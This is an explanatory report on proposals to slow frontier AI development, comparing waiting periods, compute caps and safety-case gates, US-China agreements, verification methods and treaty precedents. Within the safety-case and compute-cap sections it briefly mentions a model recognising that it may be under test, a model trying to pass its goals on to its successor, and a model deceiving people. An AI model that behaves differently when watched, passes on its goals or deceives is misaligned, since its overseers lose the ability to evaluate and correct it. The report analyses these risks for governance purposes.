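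A narrower option is to centralise or restrict only the most dangerous work, above all automated AI research, and let companies compete on everything else. Forethought's series includes such a proposal but leaves open whether it is technically feasible. This option would also require officials to tell AI research apart from ordinary programming.

The team behind *AI 2027* now prefers to spread frontier AI more widely than in the scenario's slowdown ending. Its July 2026 plan would have "multiple companies across multiple countries" develop more capable models slowly, perhaps over a decade, Axios reports. In *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a defender of the plan says it tries to reduce the concentration of power by giving more companies and countries frontier AI and letting the public see more of what they do. The defender accepts that the US and China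 could start with this plan and drift into a more authoritarian version, but argues that the alternatives have the same weakness. Several projects are also harder to monitor than one, and the plan needs many more developers to keep their promises.

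## How much time would each kind of slowdown buy?

Estimates range from a few days to about a year. The AI Futures Project calculates that putting off one training run by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by two or three days. The delay is so short because the company can keep improving its algorithms while it waits. The project thinks that limiting capabilities research to 15% of a company's compute would delay an explosion in AI progress by about a year.

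### Four ways to slow down

The simplest method is to delay a training run, as Anthropic did in November. The company then has to wait to turn its chips and ideas into a more capable model, but its researchers can still run small experiments, collect data and use existing models to write code. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, distinguishes between pausing only the big training runs and also pausing small-scale capabilities research, which would stop much more of the work.

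Under a waiting period, a company can train a new model but can't immediately use it to develop better ones. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that the developer send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights. For a set number of days, the developer could then use that version only for safety testing. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some problems, such as those involving large groups of agents, take longer to find. In an emergency, the auditor could release one version early, for instance to stop another model that was already causing damage. Training could continue during the wait, because having to stop it each time would give developers a reason to submit fewer versions for testing.

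In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton proposes a stricter version, under which companies could use only publicly released models for their own research. Outsiders would then see each model before its developer could use it to speed up its work.

An R&D compute cap covers training, experiments and the AI agents that do research. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give the example of a company that cuts these uses from 64% of its compute to 19%. It raises the share for serving customers from 19% to 51%, and the share for research that doesn't advance capabilities from 4% to 11%. The company keeps all its chips and can earn money from most of those it reassigns.

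A safety-case gate stops a company from training or using a model until it has made an adequate safety case. The delay depends on how hard the model is to make safe, so nobody can calculate it in advance.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) describes a version of the gate with a numerical limit. Independent assessors would estimate the chance that a company's work over a given period would lead to an irreversible AI takeover, and the government would cap that chance. In the paper's example, three companies may each run a risk of roughly 1% a month, which is supposed to reduce the total chance of takeover from 75% to about 40%.

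At 1% a month each, the three companies would reach a combined 40% after about 17 months. The example assumes that the dangerous stage would last 18 months at full speed, but if the gate stretched it to 30 months, each company's limit would have to be nearer 0.6% a month to keep the total at 40%.

### The AI Futures estimates

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, gives the most detailed estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). The estimates use two milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is as good at AI research as the best humans and fully automates AI R&D. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) can automate nearly all white-collar work. The table adds Larsen and Dean's rougher estimate for a compute cap.

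| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Delaying one pretraining run by six weeks | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| A 14-day waiting period, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks for SAR and 4 weeks for TED-AI |
| A 60–90 day waiting period from January 2027 | About 2 months for SAR and 3.5–5 months for TED-AI |
| A 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 | About a year for the "intelligence explosion" |

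Lifland's figures are medians from a computer model of AI research. It belongs to a family of models that AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes, and works roughly as follows:

1. Human researchers, AI models and compute for experiments together produce research.
2. Research improves software efficiency, meaning how much capability a company gets from a given amount of compute. Each improvement is harder to find than the last.
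3. Software efficiency multiplied by training compute gives "effective compute", which determines how capable the next model is.
4. The more capable model does more of the research, and the cycle repeats.

A six-week pretraining delay interrupts only the third step, and only once. If a company's current models make its research 2 times as fast as humans alone, and the postponed model would have made it 2.1 times as fast, then over 42 days the company does 84 days of human-speed research instead of 88.2. Once the new model is running, it can make up the missing 4.2 days in two days. The late training run also benefits from six more weeks of algorithmic progress. With these illustrative speeds, a six-week delay can shrink to a few days. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

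A waiting period weakens the fourth step every time the cycle repeats, and its effect grows as research speeds up. When AI contributes only a little to research, a model from two weeks ago is nearly as useful as the latest one. At Agent-4's initial multiplier of about 50, a 14-day-old model is about 700 days of human-speed research out of date. This is probably why the same wait delays TED-AI by twice as long as SAR. Waiting periods are also easier to agree on because people who doubt that AI will greatly accelerate research should expect the rule to slow them only slightly.

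#### How far to trust the numbers

Lifland calls the waiting-period estimates highly uncertain. They assume that a rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which he describes as generous. A rule that covered only major new models would let companies use a series of small upgrades.

The starting point is also uncertain, as the wide range around METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration shows. After METR published that estimate, every forecaster in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, moved their forecasts for SAR to 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. Kokotajlo's earlier forecast, a 50% chance of SAR before 2029, had been the earliest of the group. If one report can move a forecast by a year or more, "two or three days" is best read as "hardly any time".

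Other evidence makes a sudden acceleration seem less likely. The Institute for Progress (IFP) noted in August that Anthropic's own tests showed capabilities growing faster since its Mythos models, but Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up. If AI is contributing less to research than the forecasters think, waiting periods would gain less time, but there would also be more time without them.

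Simple arithmetic gives a rough check on the estimate for the compute cap. Reducing capabilities research from 64% to 15% of a company's compute cuts capabilities research compute by a factor of 4.3. If the company's total compute grows three- to fourfold every year, capabilities research compute returns to its old level after about 13 to 16 months.

Research would slow down by less than a factor of 4.3 if staff could make up for some of the missing compute. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. If labour stayed the same, the cap would initially reduce the speed of progress to 52% of what it was. But AIs that do research also run on the capped compute. If all labour shrank in the same proportion as compute, the speed would fall to 23%.

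Tadepalli thinks AI itself caused less than half of Anthropic's acceleration, while METR guesses 80%. When a company's researchers become more productive, it has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments, and that extra compute may explain much of the faster progress. If so, a cap would work better than METR's figure suggests.

### In years of research and hours of work

In *AI 2027*, Agent-4's progress multiplier has risen from about 50 to 70 by the time Safer-1, with a multiplier of 20, replaces it. At that later speed, Agent-4 would do 70 months (about 5.8 years) of human-speed algorithmic research in one month. Safer-1 takes three and a half months to do the same amount, but its overseers still have to keep up with 20 months (about 1.7 years) of research every month.

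Real AI progress is easier to express in METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR reported on 20 November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that time horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. They had grown from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours for public models, on a newer and harder set of tasks.

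If a slowdown set the whole trend back by six weeks (about 1.4 months), time horizons on any given date would be shorter by a factor of 2^(1.4/3.6), or about 1.3, given a doubling time of 3.6 months. A model that would have managed 27-hour tasks would manage tasks of about 21 hours. But Lifland expects that postponing pretraining for six weeks would cause a delay of two or three days, which would shorten time horizons by less than 2%. A full year's delay would make them about a tenth as long.

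A slowdown can also make the trend less steep. In the model from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill et al., 2025), halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of time horizons. The doubling time would rise to 7.2 months, and horizons would grow about threefold in a year instead of tenfold. This would have a bigger and more lasting effect than a one-off cut in research compute, which sets a company back but doesn't slow its growth afterwards.

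### Compute caps or safety cases?

Amodei wants the government to be able to block models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security. Lifland supports giving it that power, but thinks compute caps are a more promising way to control the pace. Both support embedded evaluators and waiting periods, though Lifland would like the waits to be longer than 90 days.

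In August the AI Futures Project considered a well-run safety-case system the best long-term option. A fixed cap gains most of its time while models are still fairly weak, whereas a safety-case gate can hold companies back when the danger is greatest. The gate also rewards safer designs, because a company might accept a much less efficient model whose reasoning people can read if that model would get through sooner. And a company that catches a model trying to pass its own goals on to its successor should stop using that model altogether, which a cap doesn't require.

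A gate depends on judgements that nobody yet knows how to make well. METR's reports on frontier companies don't estimate the probability of a catastrophe, so an assessor would have little basis for distinguishing a monthly risk of 1% from one of 3%. Models also increasingly recognise tests. *Pacing will look great in most worlds* (Iyer, 2026) reports that in 33.8% of samples, Claude Fable 5.2 mentioned that it might be in a test. Companies would press assessors to be lenient, and a hostile official could fail a company for political reasons. Lifland now sees no way to avoid disputed decisions, given the state of the science.

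A cap is much harder to apply unfairly, because every company gets the same number. But Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, warns that limits on inputs are easy to measure and also easy to game. A company could:

- describe capabilities research as safety research;
- pay another company to generate training data, then buy the data back;
- train on its customers' conversations, so that compute for customers also improves the next model;
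- leave some of its chips out of the records.

To deter companies from mislabelling work as safety research, the AI Futures Project proposes making them publish the code and results, with a few exceptions. A company that secretly improved its models this way would pay for the compute and then share the benefit with its competitors. To address the other tricks, the group proposes banning companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customer data, and giving auditors access to internal records.

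In the full online version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest that companies report their compute use every two weeks, with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects. They think strong auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, a developer capped at 15% could really be using 21%, two-fifths more than the rule allows.

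A California bill, SB 27, shows how much the time gained depends on the details. It would combine a compute cap with a waiting period from 1 April 2027, but doesn't yet specify the size of either. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who have advised one of the bill's sponsors, support it in *Analyzing SB 27* but worry about an exemption for models trained with at most 10²⁵ operations. Algorithms improve so quickly that a new small model may already be better than a larger, older one that has been through a wait of several months. Companies could then do their research with small models and barely slow down.

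The bill also wouldn't require independent checks of the companies' compute reports until October 2028. Kokotajlo's median estimate for SAR is May 2027, so on his forecast the checks would start almost a year and a half too late.

Gates and waiting periods need much the same checks as caps. Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company can break almost any slowdown rule by doing the prohibited work on chips that the auditors don't know about. Governments and companies could therefore start building the accounting system before they settle the argument about caps and gates.

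For now, the case for caps looks stronger. Auditors can count chip-hours with known errors, while assessors would have to invent a way to measure the risk of takeover. Officials would still need the power to suspend a particular model, because otherwise a company within its cap could keep using one it had caught deceiving people. Waiting periods would also help. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, LessWrong, 2026) judges caps to be similar to waiting periods or slightly better, and would ideally use both. The cap would slow research immediately, while the waiting period would do more later.

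### What the time is worth

Six weeks is enough to fix some known security problems or improve a monitoring system, but not to complete much new alignment research. METR's first assessment of Anthropic took 11 weeks, so it would not have fitted into a 60-day wait and would only just have fitted into a 90-day one. In a year, researchers could try a method on one generation of models, find out why it failed and test an improved version on the next.

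Amodei believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI doing much of the work. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the US lead over China. They disagree more about how much work would remain after an extra year than about how valuable that year would be.

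A slowdown also helps only if people use the extra time. Irving would move capabilities researchers into alignment and product work during a pause instead of dismissing them. Safety researchers need compute too, and *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to study where it should come from. In the model, a developer divides its growing compute among capabilities research, safety research and customers. Giving safety researchers some of the customers' compute, mostly early on, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. It doesn't change when new capabilities arrive.

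In Gan's model, also taking compute from capabilities research improves the result by at most one percentage point, which seems to suggest that funding safety research matters far more than slowing down. However, the result may not apply to a slowdown lasting years, because Gan limits how long any capability can be delayed. The model also assumes that more compute reliably produces useful safety knowledge. If human judgement is the main shortage, as it is for OpenBrain's alignment team, researchers might need extra time more than extra chips.

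A slowdown of a given length is probably worth more later, when researchers can study models close to the dangerous ones and use them as assistants. The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive slowing would be worthwhile by the time AI has fully automated coding. Its members disagree about whether to start slowing now.

Waiting for the ideal moment to slow down is risky because officials might not recognise it, or might change their minds before it comes. An early slowdown would give regulators practice and let companies improve their security before their models became extremely valuable to steal. Pilot schemes could provide some of that practice at lower cost. The AI Futures Project recommends beginning with a rule that reserves 5–20% of compute for safety research.

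### Would AI catch up afterwards?

A slowdown might only store up potential for later progress, known as an "overhang". AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that a restriction on training compute leads to rapid progress afterwards only if someone suddenly lifts or evades the restriction and AI can then return to roughly where it would otherwise have been.

Delaying training without slowing research is the approach most likely to cause a sudden jump in capabilities. Suppose a government banned large training runs for six months and left everything else alone. On METR's trend, time horizons would normally grow about 3.2 times in that period, through a series of models that people could test and get used to. After the ban, the first new model could make most of that jump at once. During the ban, spies could also steal the unused algorithms, and a foreign developer could train with them.

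The essay *AI pause will likely backfire* opposes a pause partly for this reason. It argues that almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment comes from sudden jumps in capability. That is a good argument against banning only training but a weaker one against a compute cap, which also slows the research that produces new algorithms.

A cap also creates an overhang, because the chips it diverts to customers can go back to research. A company that raised research's share of its compute from 15% back to 64% overnight would have 4.3 times as much research compute. By the formula Tadepalli uses, this would make research nearly twice as fast even without more human or AI labour, and the company would probably have more of both.

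wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that AI progress depends heavily on investors' enthusiasm, and that a pause would probably end that enthusiasm. AI would then improve only as fast as chips did, perhaps for a very long time. wolajacy considers this a reason not to pause, because they think never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

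Investors would have more reason to stay if companies could sell the compute they took out of research, as the company in Larsen and Dean's example does. Demand might eventually weaken without better models to sell, but the company would still have a business in the meantime. Once the cap ended, the company could use the same chips for a burst of research.

A government could limit that burst by lifting the cap slowly. Raising it by about 13% a month would take a company from 15% to 64% in a year. Regulators could stop the increases if new models became dangerous faster than expected, but they would have to set the schedule beforehand, since companies would press to end the cap sooner once it began to rise.

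## Would other countries have to agree, and could compliance be checked?

The US could probably slow down alone for several months, perhaps a year, before China caught up. A longer slowdown would need agreement from China and eventually from other countries. Governments can already find very large data centres, but they can't yet confirm that another country isn't secretly improving AI somewhere else.

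### How far ahead the US is

Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months on Epoch AI's index of combined test results, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In September, Western experts generally put the gap at around six months, according to *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026). *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in November that it could grow to nine months, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on another model's answers).

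Other figures make the race look closer. Bloomberg Intelligence measured a 6% performance gap in June, down from 9% in May, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3%. Percentages don't convert easily into months, because scores bunch together as models approach the maximum score on a test. Public tests can also overstate the ability of a model whose developer has trained for them. *How far behind are open models?* found that models with downloadable weights, which include many of the leading Chinese ones, were 4 to 6 months behind the best closed models on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones.

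If the US stopped, China might need longer than seven months to catch up, because Chinese developers learn a lot from American models and research and would have less to learn as they drew closer. The AI Futures Project guesses that a gap of 4 to 8 months would take about 12 months to close. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates that a country six months behind would take that long only if about 81% of its progress initially came from the leader's ideas. Nobody has measured that share. If it is much lower, or if spies steal the latest weights, the US would have less than a year before China caught up.

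### A year alone or several years together

Amodei proposes slowing American developers by law and using export controls to keep China behind. His September essay asked Washington to stop selling China powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad, according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Anthropic likewise argues that democracies must lead in AI so they can shape its rules.

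Lifland doubts that the American lead is long enough to make AI safe. He would have the US pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. The US would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and would then go as slowly as it could without losing.

Gan's computer model gives a rough idea of what an agreement would add. It has a leader and a follower that starts six months behind. It assumes a very high initial risk, taken from an AI Futures Project example, so the differences between the rows matter more than the percentages.

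| What the countries do | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Both race | 80% |
| The leader uses only older models for its research, and the follower races | 87% |
| The leader gives 5% of its compute to capabilities research and 25% to safety, and the follower races | 41% |
| The leader pauses for 12 months, and the follower races | 29% |
| Both pause for 12 months | 27% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% |
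| Both pause for 36 months | 2% |

For a one-year pause, the agreement reduces the risk by only two percentage points. Its main value is that it lets the pause continue after the follower would otherwise have caught up.

The second row resembles the waiting period Amodei recommends. It does badly because it slows the leader most near the end, when models are most dangerous and the follower can catch up. A compute cap spreads the delay more evenly.

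All these figures assume that the first country to build AI better than human scientists in every field can prevent a catastrophe in the other country. Without that assumption, the risk is 94% if the leader pauses alone for 12 months and 79% if both pause for 24 months. In that case, an agreement that expired before both countries knew how to build such AI safely would achieve much less.

Tighter export controls and better security would gain the leader months at most. The follower's catch-up time rises from 12 months to 13.3 if its research capacity grows half as fast, or to 14.9 if it absorbs the leader's ideas at half the rate.

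### Two proposed agreements

The AI Futures Project's July 2026 plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, is a scenario like *AI 2027*, but it describes what the group thinks should happen. According to the group's announcement, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not acted decisively. In the scenario, the two governments do act, and they delay it until 2040.

The two countries make their deal in 2029, but AI keeps improving for years. They declare their compute, let inspectors count the chips, and train models only in audited data centres. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) puts the share of chips they would track at 98.5%. Companies must also make their research public, so nobody can hide a dangerous breakthrough. In 2035, when models are as good as the top human experts, both countries pause for five years to work on alignment. Rodriguez and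 Cox write that economic growth would still roughly double every year during the slowdown.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose something much stricter in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Their draft treaty would prohibit any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of the number used to train GPT-4. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. People could continue to use existing models.

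Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Running at 40% of their top speed, 16 H100s would take 18 days to reach the lower threshold and about five years to reach the upper one. A small unmonitored cluster could therefore break the approval rule fairly quickly but would be nearly useless for training a large model.

| | Plan A | Scher and colleagues' draft |
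|---|---|---|
| New models | Allowed in audited data centres until 2035, then paused | Prohibited above 10²⁴ operations |
| Research | Open to the public, with limits to slow better algorithms | Prohibited if it leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating easier to hide |
| Who decides | American and Chinese regulators, who bargain with other countries | A council of the US and China, which can add members |
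| Enforcement | Each side can reach the other's newest computers if the deal collapses | Sanctions, export controls, visa bans and, if necessary, disruption of secret projects |
| End | Restart in 2040 | When experts agree that alignment methods work, possibly after decades |

The proposals differ most over research. In the comments on the Plan A announcement, one critic argued that someone would probably discover an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and that publishing research would speed this up. The critic wanted to limit advanced knowledge to people with security clearances and have Chinese and American officials watch each other's laboratories. Another commenter replied that both governments would then know about such an algorithm and either could secretly use it.

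Neither arrangement solves that problem, but publication seems more dangerous once small groups can use what they read to do serious damage. Before then, publication lets many more people find mistakes in the companies' safety work. One of Plan A's authors accepted in the same discussion that a version of the stricter plan might be better than theirs.

Scher and colleagues also think that a deal between only the US and China would fail within a couple of years, when the next country caught up. They expect the two powers to bring in almost every other country by offering security and access to permitted AI, and by applying economic pressure. A country that refused would have trouble buying chips, since American companies and their allies control most of the supply.

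### Verification, layer by layer

Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, describes two basic difficulties. A country can show inspectors what it is doing, but it can't easily prove that it isn't doing something else. And the more it shows them, the more they may learn about its military and commercial secrets.

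#### Intelligence

Intelligence agencies can already find large sites. Satellites show construction, cooling equipment and power lines, and agencies can also follow hiring, payments and chip purchases. Arms treaties from SALT I in 1972 to New START in 2010 allowed this kind of monitoring and prohibited interference with it.

Scher (2026) warns in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that AI research is harder to find than past weapons programmes, because only its chips and data centres leave much physical trace. Scher suggests offering whistleblowers money, anonymity and asylum for their families.

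#### Chip registration

With a register, inspectors would know how many chips they should be able to find. New chips are fairly easy to count because a few factories make nearly all the advanced ones. Chips already sold are harder to count, especially smuggled ones. The 1.5% that Plan A leaves untracked would have been about 300,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. No international register exists, and the US has dropped its own rule requiring companies to report large clusters.

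#### Inspections

Inspectors would then visit the declared sites to check that the chips were there and doing permitted work. Nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors have done similar checks for decades, but no treaty gives foreign inspectors access to AI data centres.

Inspectors could rerun random samples of a company's recorded work on a computer they trusted and compare the results. If 1% of the work didn't match the records, 300 random samples would have a 95% chance of including some of it. The difficulty is letting inspectors do this without giving them the company's algorithms or its customers' data. The method is still under development, and it can't detect work on undeclared chips.

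#### Tamper-resistant hardware

A chip could show roughly where it is by using a secret key to sign a message from a server. If the server receives the reply within 10 milliseconds of sending the message, the chip must be within 1,500 km of the server, because no signal travels faster than light. But somebody who extracted the key could send the reply from a different machine.

Chips or attached devices might also report whether they were training a model or only running one. This would let inspectors visit less often and owners use their chips for more purposes. Location checks are close to practical use, but chips that can reliably report how they are being used to a hostile government, and resist that government's tampering, are still prototypes.

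#### Limits on research

Research is the hardest to check. Scher lists 28 possible methods, including interviews, undercover operations, auditors inside companies and AI that searches code for prohibited work. Some exist in other fields, but others need much more development. An AI reviewer, for example, would have to be honest and hard to fool, and inspectors would have to know that nobody had bypassed it.

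Scher cites an estimate that about half the algorithmic innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, needed fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. No known method could find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually need more chips.

The number of people who matter is also manageable, probably tens of thousands. Scher guesses that a criminal ban would cut research effort to 1–10% of its former level. AI systems that do research would be much easier to hide than human researchers, so this layer weakens as AI improves.

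| Layer | What it can check | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Large secret sites, and people or money moving to a project | In use |
| Chip registration | How many chips exist and who has them | Company records, but no international register |
| Inspections | Declared data centres | In use for other weapons, but not for AI |
| Tamper-resistant hardware | Where chips are and what they are doing | Location checks nearly ready, the rest prototypes |
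| Limits on research | Secret work on algorithms | Interviews and audits are possible now, automated methods need work |

Plan A allows one to two years to develop the missing technology. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that the AI Futures Project itself rates core work on inspections and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track. The Oxford report, however, considers several approaches workable and argues that investing in verification now would make later agreements cheaper and less threatening to the countries involved.

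### A hidden cluster

Suppose a developer keeps 5% of its former compute in a secret cluster. For OpenAI at the end of 2025, that would have been 87,000 H100-equivalents, using roughly 100 megawatts.

Gan assumes that the speed of research is proportional to the square root of compute. A hidden cluster with 5% of the developer's former compute would then work at 22% of the developer's former speed. Without outside help, it would need about 27 months to make the progress the developer used to make in six, or about 16 months if its owners could double the number of chips every six months. Inspectors therefore have to watch deliveries of new chips as closely as they search for old ones.

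The speed also depends on who does the research. If AI models did all of it and their labour shrank along with the compute, a formula like the one Tadepalli uses would put the cluster at about 5% of its former speed. It would then need ten years to make up the six months.

A slow cluster also gives monitors longer to find it. If they had an independent 5% chance of finding it each month, they would have a 75% chance of finding it within 27 months but only a 56% chance within 16. These odds are illustrative, and monitors might do much worse against a government that built the site underground. Plan A considers a Chinese project hidden beneath a hydroelectric dam, where it would have its own electricity, and concludes that the project would probably fail.

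### Why a pause gets harder to keep

Gan's paper also examines when two rival governments would agree to pause and keep their word. The leader proposes how much monitoring both should pay for, and the follower accepts or refuses. If it accepts, each government then decides whether to pause or secretly advance. A government that catches the other advancing can go back to racing if it finds out in time.

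In Gan's main example, each country's payoff is 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, 1.0 if both race and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of catching it in time reaches about 32%, because a cheating country's average payoff is then 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5. But each country gains only 1.5 by pausing together instead of racing, so cooperation is possible only if enough monitoring to deter cheating costs each country no more than that.

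Cheating gets harder to catch the longer a pause lasts, because compute keeps growing while the models don't improve. A follower that starts cheating after two years has far more chips than one that starts on the first day, and needs less time to overtake the paused leader. Monitors then have less time to catch it, so they must search harder and spend more.

| Month of the pause | Time a cheating follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring |
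|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 |

The cost passes 1.5 after 18.9 months. After that, the agreement can hold only if monitoring becomes cheaper or the benefit from cooperating grows, even though the visible gap between the two countries hasn't changed.

The 18.9-month figure depends on several assumptions and is not a forecast. It assumes that compute doubles every six months, that monitors never raise a false alarm, and that a country can restart its own work immediately after catching the other cheating. It also assumes that the follower gains a decisive advantage by overtaking the paused leader, and that a cheating leader would always need 12 months to gain one. Gan invented the payoffs and the cost of monitoring because no evidence exists for them.

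Changing these assumptions moves the date a lot. Cooperation lasts only 10.9 months if there is a two-month delay before restarting, or if compute doubles every three months. It lasts 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much, but if monitoring costs twice as much, an agreement is impossible from the start. If both countries also promise to do the same amount of safety research, and inspectors can check this, cooperation lasts 25.5 months because pausing is more valuable.

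A greater fear of catastrophe doesn't always deter cheating. When Gan uses the very high risks from the earlier table, a race at the start would be so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to cheating by racing. The follower knows this, so the threat of a race doesn't deter it. Safety research makes the threat believable after about six months, but monitoring becomes too expensive after about ten months.

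Even an agreement that meets Gan's conditions offers limited protection. Monitoring that only just deters a rational government would still miss 68% of attempts, and governments sometimes take risks that a rational one would avoid.

This is a difficulty for Plan A, whose pause lasts five years and follows several years of rapid growth in compute. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* calls the extra chips "dry tinder" that could make progress faster and more dangerous if a pause ended badly. One supporter in the discussion of Plan A preferred slowing the supply of compute to concentrating on algorithms, and guessed that this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. In Gan's model, limiting the growth of compute would make the catch-up time shrink more slowly. It would also cost chipmakers and cloud companies far more.

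### How an agreement would end

Most arms treaties cover how one country can withdraw in more detail than when the treaty should end for everyone. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined nine agreements on weapons and the environment and found that none set criteria for ending the whole treaty. Such criteria may matter more for AI, because a few years of research might make it safe, which isn't true of nuclear weapons, and countries would give up large economic benefits while they waited.

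A fixed end date for the limits is easy to check, but companies could prepare for it by stockpiling chips and ideas. Requiring experts to agree that AI is safe would address safety directly, but governments would have to choose the experts and might ignore an unwelcome answer. Finke recommends combining the two. The limits would last for a fixed period, during which a new organisation would decide what evidence could justify relaxing them. Governments would then raise the limit on training compute in steps.

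A country could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances after giving four months' notice. Finke bases the notice period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about four months. This would give the other countries time to respond if a country outside the agreement was building one. But a government could prepare secretly before giving notice. After 24 months in Gan's example, a follower needs only 5.7 months to catch up. If it stopped obeying the limits as soon as it gave notice, it could make more than two-thirds of that progress during the notice period.

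### Three precedents

The Baruch Plan of June 1946 was an attempt to control a dangerous technology while one country had a clear lead. The US proposed that an international authority own or manage the world's dangerous nuclear activities and inspect the rest. The US would give up its bombs once the system worked. No country could veto punishment for violations.

The Soviet Union wanted the US to destroy its bombs first, and objected to the inspections and the loss of its veto. The Baruch Plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. China could make a similar complaint about any AI agreement that kept it behind the US while export controls continued. Plan A partly addresses this by letting both countries keep developing AI for years, whereas the draft by Scher and colleagues explicitly gives up the American lead.

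The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is more encouraging. The US and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, and had destroyed almost 2,700 by mid-1991. Each side declared its missiles, let the other check the numbers and watch the destruction, and accepted inspections at short notice. For 13 years, American inspectors also lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and checked what left the gate, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same in Utah.

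Inspectors could watch a chip factory in much the same way. But missiles are large, and if a treaty bans a whole class of them, a single one is evidence of cheating. AI chips have many permitted uses, so inspectors would have to know what each cluster was being used for. Inspections also don't guarantee that an agreement will last. Those under the INF Treaty ended in 2001, the US accused Russia in 2014 of testing a prohibited missile, and the treaty collapsed in 2019.

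The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western governments learned the size of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. In 2001 the US rejected a proposed inspection system, arguing that it would expose secrets without catching cheats.

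AI research resembles biology more than missiles, because the same small laboratory can do harmless or prohibited work. It took 14 years for a defector to reveal the Soviet biological weapons programme. An AI agreement with rules on research but no effective monitoring could fail in the same way, and much faster.

A right to inspect doesn't guarantee that compliance will be checked. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, which can't refuse, but no government has ever used this power.

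### Political objections

Friedman doubts that any such system can be truly "trustless", as Plan A's supporters hope. Governments would still have to trust the first declarations of compute, the inspectors, the monitoring equipment and whoever settled disputes. A new leader might also decide that the deal no longer served the country. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* also criticises how Plan A decides which training methods to prohibit. Countries publish what they are doing, and a majority, weighted by bargaining power, bans whatever it considers unsafe, so weaker countries might not see the arrangement as a deal.

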